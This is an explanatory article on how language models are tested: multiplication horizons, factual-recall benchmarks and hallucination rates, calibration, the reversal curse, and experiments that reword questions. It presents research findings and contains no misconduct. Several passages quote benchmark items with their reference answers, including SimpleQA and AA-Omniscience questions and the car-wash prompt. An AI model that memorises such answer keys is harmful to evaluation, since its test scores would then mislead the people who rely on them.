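Testing every case finds errors that a sample would probably miss. If a model got only one of the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127 wrong, a random test of 1,000 of them would miss it 94% of the time. Testing every case also produces a specific problem that anyone with access to the model can try. But the horizon does not measure how common errors are. GPT-5.2 may have answered all the other pairs involving 127 correctly, or many of them wrongly, and its horizon would still be 126. The title of Sato's paper is also stronger than the result, which is that the model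 got at least one of the 32 five-digit strings wrong.

### How the horizon changes with model size

To see how the horizon relates to accuracy, Sato tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. Model sizes are given in billions of parameters (B). Sato also measured each model's horizon with four other wordings of the prompt, such as "Compute a x b" instead of the multiplication alone.

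| Model size | Horizon, standard prompt | Horizon, range over five prompts | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Correlation with frequency in text | Errors off by 10, 20, ... or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0 | 0–10 | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5B | 20 | 10–20 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 78% |
| 3B | 15 | 9–15 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 76% |
| 7B | 22 | 21–22 | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14B | 26 | 26–43 | 97.1% | 0.07 | 87% |
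| 32B | 33 | 33–46 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 86% |
| 72B | 42 | 40–45 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

Accuracy and the horizon both tend to rise with model size, but not always together. Between the 1.5B and 7B models, accuracy rises from 76% to 93% while the horizon barely changes. Between the 32B and 72B models, accuracy is nearly the same (140 and 141 errors), but the horizon grows from 33 to 42. Accuracy also depends on the range of products the tester chooses. On products up to 20 × 20, the 7B and 72B models are almost equally accurate, although their horizons are 22 and 42.

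Sato interprets the pattern as a shift from memory to calculation. A model that has memorised many products will have gaps wherever the training text lacked one, and gaps among small numbers keep the horizon low, whereas a model that follows a procedure errs mostly on products that are hard to work out, which tend to involve larger numbers. Some of the first failures fit this account. The 0.5B model answered 2 for 1 × 1, and the 1.5B model answered 42 for 1 × 21. The 32B model first failed at 34 × 29, where it answered 1,006 instead of 986, an error of 20 with the last digit correct.

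How often a product appears in web text seems to matter less in larger models, though the change is much milder than the correlations in the table suggest. Sato counted how often each product occurs in C4, a large collection of web text, and checked whether the models tended to be right on the common ones. The correlation falls from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the two largest, but much of this fall would happen even if memory mattered just as much, because a model that is right 98.6% of the time makes few errors for frequency to explain. Even if all of those errors fell on the rarest products, the correlation could not exceed about 0.21, compared with about 0.86 for a model that is right 55% of the time. (Both limits ignore ties between equally common products.) As a share of these limits, the correlation drops from about 31% to about 18%.

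The errors are better evidence for Sato's view. Among the 0.5B model's wrong answers, 58% were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, a slip a person might make in long multiplication. For the 72B model, the share was 90%. Larger models also lost more accuracy on products that require carrying, which should not affect a model that simply recalls the answer. These are inferences from outputs, and researchers can test them more directly by examining the calculations inside a network.

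### Objections to the measure

The horizon depends on the prompt. With the standard wording, Qwen2.5-3B made no errors up to 15, but with "Compute a x b" it failed at 13. The 14B model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across prompts. So a horizon of 126 does not guarantee that GPT-5.2 will multiply two-digit numbers correctly in the middle of a conversation about a mortgage. For work where errors are dangerous, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and relying on the lowest result, which helps, though no tester can try every wording.

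The measure is also unstable. If a model has a horizon of 100, and a slightly altered version of it gets a single problem of size 10 wrong, the horizon falls to 9 even though the two are almost equally accurate. Sato accepts this and argues that an alarm should be sensitive. That is reasonable, but that sensitivity makes the horizon a poor way to rank models or track progress, because one error can outweigh thousands of correct answers.

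Another objection is that the test banned tools, when a model that passed every multiplication to a calculator might have an unlimited horizon. Sato excluded tools to measure the model itself, and because models can misuse them. The prompt also asked for the integer alone, which left no room to write out the working. Few people could multiply 127 by 82 under those conditions. The multiplication result is therefore weak evidence about a product that can use a calculator or write out steps. The errors on parity and parentheses are harder to excuse, since a person can solve both kinds of problem at a glance.

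The method is also limited by the computation it needs. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the size of the numbers, and the number of strings doubles with each added character. Sato made the search up to about ten times faster, partly by checking the digits of the known answer in one pass of the network instead of generating them one at a time. Exhaustive testing is still practical only for short problems with answers that a computer can check, so there is no equivalent for questions about history or law.

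### Why the same prompt can get different answers

The same question can get different answers mainly because of sampling. The prompt may also differ without the user knowing, because chat products can add instructions, the date or notes from earlier conversations to the text the model reads.

Greedy decoding removes the effect of sampling, but answers can still vary because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of operations for each token, and the order of the additions can affect the last digits of the result.

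That order can depend on other users' requests. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the software may divide up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour and a quiet one. Usually the most probable token stays the same, but if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the two answers may then diverge completely.

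In a small measurement of this kind of effect, Sato found that one of the faster search methods, which performs the same calculations in a different order, changed the result on fewer than 1% of problems and didn't change any of the horizons. Sato advises anyone using a model for critical work to keep the calculations consistent between testing and use. Rounding matters only when the model gives its top answers nearly equal probability, so it can't explain an error that the model makes with high confidence.

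Because answers vary, a few correct ones are weak evidence of reliability. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. Humanity's First Exam tries each prompt six times, so if a model had a 1% chance of error on a prompt, all six answers would be correct 94% of the time. To be reasonably sure that a model gets a question wrong less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

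## Tests of factual recall and of admitting ignorance

Tests of factual recall use a sample of questions because nobody can list all the facts that people might ask a chatbot about, whereas a computer can work out every product up to 127 × 127. Each question calls for a short answer that a grader can compare with a reference answer. A model's score depends on which facts the testers pick and on how they treat the answer "I don't know".

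### Short questions about obscure facts

SimpleQA, the question set that Oumi used to test Google's search summaries, dates from October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), paid trainers browsed the web and wrote questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. For most questions, OpenAI also required that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had given a false answer. GPT-4o scored less than 40% on the finished set of 4,326 questions.

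The questions are easy to mark but hard to answer. One asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, an American university basketball team, in the 2017–18 season (25). Another asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (24 June 1896). A model that gets 40% of such questions right may still know every capital city, so a low score does not show that it lacks common facts. OpenAI wanted hard questions because leading models already had top scores on older sets such as TriviaQA (2017). Choosing questions that models had failed also lowers the scores, as it did in Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions.

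Some of the reference answers are doubtful. When a third trainer answered a random 1,000 questions, 5.6% of the answers differed from the reference answers, and half of these differences came from faults in the questions, such as websites that contradict each other. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so even a model with perfect knowledge might score only 97%.

The set was also lopsided. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and that almost a third of all the questions asked for a date. The Google researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, and questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers. They then corrected or dropped questions with conflicting sources, and accepted a range of values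 for numerical answers.

Their measure, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. If a model attempts m of n questions and answers c correctly, its score is 2c/(n + m), usually multiplied by 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0 before the researchers dealt with the conflicting sources and 58.4 afterwards. They then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The model had not changed, so differences of a few points between versions of a test mean little.

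*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests knowledge that people use at work. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources and removed or rewrote the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

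By autumn 2026, nearly all the models answered many of the questions correctly, so those questions no longer separated them. Version 1.1, released in October, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company filtered out these saturated questions, removed 600 that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

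### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

AI models grade the answers in all three tests. SimpleQA's grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect, because a false claim counts as an error even when it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

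AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partly correct answers. The reference answer for the energy content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partly correct, since it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and declines a questions, its scores are:

- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
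- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a), the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.
- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), which adds a point for each correct answer and takes one away for each incorrect one. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines everything scores 0.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a net score of 20. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 86%. Out of 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and about 37 incorrectly, and it declined or partially answered the other 6. The hallucination rate is 37 out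 of the 43 questions it did not get right, and the net score is 57 − 37.

If the accuracy A and the hallucination rate H are written as fractions, the net score is 100 × (A − H(1 − A)), so any two of the three figures determine the third. The table shows how two rival models did on the same test, calculated with this formula and with the counts rounded.

| Model, April 2026 | Right per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
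|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered 11 more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7 but also gave nearly twice as many false answers. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 70% for either of the other two models.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score assumes that a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on that assumption, and would still do so as long as the harm was at least about two-thirds of the good. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. A false answer about a drug dose may do far more harm than a right one does good, in which case even the net score penalizes false answers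 too little.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The rate can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its successor answers 70 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declines 5. The successor gives 15 fewer false answers, but the hallucination rate rises from 67% (40 of the 60 questions not answered correctly) to 83% (25 of 30).

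Developers also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) traced the change through archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. On AA-Omniscience, Astra had a rate of 51% and Sol had a rate of 92%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know its denominator and what kind of questions the model was asked.

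### Scores of the leading models in late 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 answered slightly more questions correctly (39% against 36%). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the same version of the test.

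Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the harder version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12 questions in 100 incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21 it did not get right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Even if a model with that rate answered no questions correctly, it would give only 4 false answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Fable 5.2. But the two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly than Fable. A model with Fable's accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would have a net score of 78, far above any model's actual score. Neither Gemini model beat the third-best score of 64, so their accuracy can be at most about 66%. Someone who wants as many answers as possible would do better with Fable 5.2, while someone who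 can't check the answers might prefer Gemini.

A model's factual recall and its tendency to admit ignorance can improve separately. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 14 points above the previous best in accuracy but had the same hallucination rate as its predecessor, 88%. It gave fewer false answers only because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly in admitting ignorance. Its accuracy was just 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its hallucination rate fell by nearly half.

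These scores come from a single run through the questions. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with some of the models and found that the total hardly varied, which makes the ranking dependable. Individual answers can still change from run to run even when the total is stable.

### What makes a model decline

How often a model says "I don't know" depends heavily on its instructions. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. The research group Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified on new models, used to give them only the question, with no instructions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that with this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Such differences make accuracy hard to compare, because a model that guesses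 instead of declining has some chance of being right.

Epoch AI tried nine instructions on 12 models to find one that would stop them from refusing to answer. Since August 2026 it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. So a model that refuses a question may still have an answer to offer, and a model that rarely refuses under one instruction may refuse often under another. Most chatbot users give no instruction about guessing, so they get whatever balance between guessing and refusing the developer chose in post-training.

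A model can decline at the right moments only if it has some measure of its own uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. OpenAI measured this in 2024 by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but all of them overstated it.

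OpenAI also asked each question 100 times and counted how often each answer came back. More frequent answers were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer given 60 times out of 100 was right about 60% of the time. Repeating a question can therefore reveal some of a model's uncertainty even when each answer is worded confidently, but it can't reveal errors that the model makes every time.

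When a question has a false premise, the right response is to object to the question. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for reasoning, objected to only about 35%. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who published the results, thinks that reasoning models often use the extra time to try to make sense of the questions. Anthropic's models did best, so performance depends on more than size and reasoning time.

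### What web search changes

Models take all these tests without web search, because the tests measure what a model has learned. Many chatbots search the web, where the answers to SimpleQA's questions can be found. In Oumi's test of October 2025, Google's search summaries answered 85% of the questions correctly. Haas and colleagues had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 4,326 questions without search, and its F1 score was 55.1. F1 is never lower than accuracy, so the model got at most 55% right. The two systems may have used different versions of Gemini, but a gap of 30 points is probably too large for that to explain.

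SimpleQA probably overstates how much search helps, though. OpenAI's trainers wrote the questions while browsing, and kept those on which two people had found the same answer. Questions from ordinary users may have no clear source, or several that disagree. Search also adds ways to fail, since the model has to choose a good query, pick a reliable source and report it correctly.

Google DeepMind (2025) scores recall and search separately in a group of tests called FACTS. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the recall questions and 55% fewer on the search questions. The two tests use different questions, so these figures don't measure how much search helps any one model.

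Models still make many errors on harder questions. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source to check whether it supported the claim. Web search did not always reduce errors, and even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. A model can find a real document and still cite it for a claim it does not contain, which is harder for a reader to notice than an invented title. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

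Models still need recall when they can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the terms and abbreviations in a question before it can search for them well. It also has to recognise that it needs to search. A model that is confident in a false date may not look it up, so poor calibration can do harm even when a search tool is available. The researchers suggest that a small model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit work that involves search. It answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it usually declined questions it could not answer correctly and could have passed them to a search tool.

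### The reversal curse

A model may answer a question correctly but fail when asked about the same fact in the reverse direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer "Who is B?".

"The Reversal Curse" describes an experiment in which GPT-3 received further training on facts about fictional people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", so that its earlier training could not help. Some of the training sentences put the name first, and others put the description first. When the test kept the order of the training sentence, GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer for 97% of the description-first facts and 50% of the name-first facts. When the test reversed the order, it scored about 0% on both. GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the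 dataset, so it had not even partly learned the reverse.

A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This result is harder to interpret than the first experiment's, because GPT-4 might have declined some questions if post-training had discouraged it from discussing private individuals. The first experiment used invented facts, which rules out that explanation for the basic effect.

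The cause is probably how pretraining works. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the model give a high probability to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". That step does not adjust what the model predicts after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Many articles mention Cruise and then his mother, but few start with her. The web usually contains well-known facts in both orders, which is one reason the problem rarely shows up in everyday questions.

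Later experiments support this account. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained models on invented biographies and found that they could almost never name a person from the details unless the training text put the details before the name. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The problem also largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" can say who her son is, so a model with web search can answer the question if the search finds the right sentence.

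ChatGPT's mistake about the first woman to climb Aoraki/Mount Cook may be an example of this, because it had earlier linked the climber to the ascent correctly when the question began with her name. Different models may have given the two answers, so the example is only suggestive. It still shows why one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has never learned a fact.

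## Experiments that reword a question or change its numbers

Someone who knows how to add can add 31 and 8 as well as 42 and 7, whether the numbers count toys or apples. Researchers test whether models can do the same by changing a question without changing the method needed to solve it, then comparing the answers. A model that applies the general method should be about as accurate after the change. If its accuracy changes a lot, something irrelevant to the method, such as a name or the order of a list, must be affecting the answer. Humanity's First Exam uses families of question variants for the same reason.

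The inference holds only if the change is irrelevant. Larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, an added sentence can make the question ambiguous, and a small difference between two scores can arise by chance. Most disputes about these experiments concern one of these problems.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on a question that says how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, and the number of brothers makes no difference. They wrote four variations that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each to the models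 at least 30 times.

Most of the conventional models, which date largely from 2023 and 2024, did badly. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The others stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another, and this held when the accompanying instructions changed. With 60 attempts at each variation, the gap is too large to be chance.

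The researchers then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the opening sentence and changed only the question: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that had failed badly on the original did well on all of these questions, whatever the numbers. They could handle family relations and add one, but did not reliably combine the two. When GPT-4 and the other better models answered the original correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too, so they were able to solve the problem but did not do so reliably.

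Later models did better on the original problem, but not always because they had learned the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the problem became public, solved nearly all the original variations but failed on a closely related version that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspected that the original problem was in its training data, and showed that this could explain the pattern by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of that problem. The small model went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most variations, but still did poorly on the version with Bob.

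To reduce this risk, they tested reasoning models on less familiar versions, including one about friends instead of siblings. The table compares some of the scores with results on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The last two models in the table are smaller and were trained on the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model.

| Reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Friends version |
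|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did far better than conventional ones on average, but most still scored very differently from one variation to another. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were more consistent and averaged above 70% across the less familiar versions, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had been trained on similar questions. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The study also has only four to six variations of each problem, which is enough to reveal large differences in scores but not to show which numbers cause errors.

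### School word problems with new names and numbers

A better-known experiment of the same type came from Apple in October 2024. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, and gave the tests to 25 models.

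Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between tests. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

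The statistics don't support much of this. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82% on the new versions. If a model had an 82% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Across 50 such tests, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 17 points, so the observed spread was no larger than chance would produce. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) found no statistically significant difference between the original and new questions for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new questions and one did better.

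The new questions also required harder arithmetic. In the paper's example template, the original problem involved 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight. That is more than the earlier criticism had found, probably because they compared versions of the same question, which makes the test more sensitive. When they controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. In the other four, something besides larger numbers seems to have mattered, but all 20 models are small and old.

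One result from Apple survived the statistical criticism. Every model did significantly worse when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, and one model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

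The size of this effect depends on which clauses count as irrelevant. Apple did not release the questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on them. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as one stating that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant, and on those questions the models' accuracy fell by between zero and two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

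The loss nearly vanished even for GPT-4o, a model from the original study, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Much of the original drop may have come from ambiguous questions. But the evidence is thin, because 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and a second AI judge would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error, since small kiwis still count toward the total number of kiwis.

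### Probable answers and reordered lists

A model's accuracy can depend on the wording of the correct answer as well as the wording of the question. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

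Next-token prediction could explain this. Suppose the message decodes to "the cat sat on the mug". The coded letters spell "mug", but "mat" is the more common ending in ordinary text, so a model may write "mat" if its decoding is uncertain. In a 2024 follow-up study, McCoy's team found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better on such tasks but still did best when the answer was probable. Similarly, in Sato's multiplication tests, the link between accuracy and how often a product appears in web text was weaker in larger models but did not vanish.

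The order of a short list can change a model's answer. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models more than 60 million questions about whether a set of three or four items contained a given item. The models answered 98.6% of them correctly on average, but Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied that the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contains "East" and got the question wrong when Spades came before Clubs. The researchers tried every order and found that many sets a model usually handled correctly had at least one order that made it fail.

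### Walking or driving to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. The post spread widely and drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

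Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. In Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the company reports that 11 models said "drive" when asked once. It then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5 |
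| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Ten attempts give only a rough measure, so some of the 33 models that never answered correctly may be able to. Correct answers also did not always come from sound reasoning. In the single-attempt test, Perplexity's Sonar said "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten attempts, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

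Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, put the same choice to 10,000 people for Opper, and just 71.5% correctly said "drive". That is about the same as GPT-5, and only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have clicked without reading, but at least some of the wrong answers were probably real mistakes, because random guessing could explain all of them only if 57% of the participants had guessed.

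The models do not seem to lack the relevant knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it said "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Telling it in advance that the car was parked in the driveway raised its score to only 6 out of 20. Instructing it to write down the situation and the task before answering raised the score to 17. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

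This remedy can fail when the instruction is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that with the same kind of instruction, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt from a working product, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

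### How distance outweighs the purpose of the trip

A model that says "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be there, or it may have only a weak preference for walking. To find out which, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the probability that each of seven open models gave to each answer. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to the probability of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

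If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for the coffee shop. The purpose of the trip lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, so that approximately:

score for the car wash = score for the coffee shop at the same distance − a constant

The constant ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. For six of the seven models, it was too small to outweigh the short distance, and they did not switch to "drive" until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

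The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its score followed the same pattern. It only mildly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, or about 71% for "walk". Subtracting its constant of 2.5 gives −1.6, or about 17% for "walk". In Opper's test, where models also had to give a reason, it said "drive" only once in ten attempts. A preference this weak can apparently flip when the format changes.

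Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. When they removed or contradicted the distance, every model shifted towards answering "drive". Removing or contradicting the purpose of the trip had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. The size of this difference depended heavily on the replacement text. The effect of distance was 1.2 to 19 times as large as that of purpose with a neutral phrase, and 8.7 to 38 times as large with a contradictory one. Li and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on the distance curves, which need no replacement text. They conclude that a prominent cue mainly determines the decision and the unstated requirement only shifts it.

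A test made up entirely of questions like the car wash would reward a model that always picks the more cautious option. The researchers avoided this with 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes a requirement and so reverses the right choice, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They tested ten models available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time when the requirement applied, but acted as if it still applied in 18% of the cases where it did not. The people who checked the scenarios made the same error 10% of the time. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two cases apart as well as the checkers did. The checkers' results look better than they otherwise would because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the checkers had largely agreed.

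Models still had the most trouble with requirements that an object be present, meeting them 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. When the researchers scored both halves of each pair, prompts to list preconditions or break down the goal produced a statistically reliable improvement in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and model, and that improvement was small. Jo's instruction may therefore have worked partly by making models more likely to say "drive" in general, which a test with a single right answer can't rule out.

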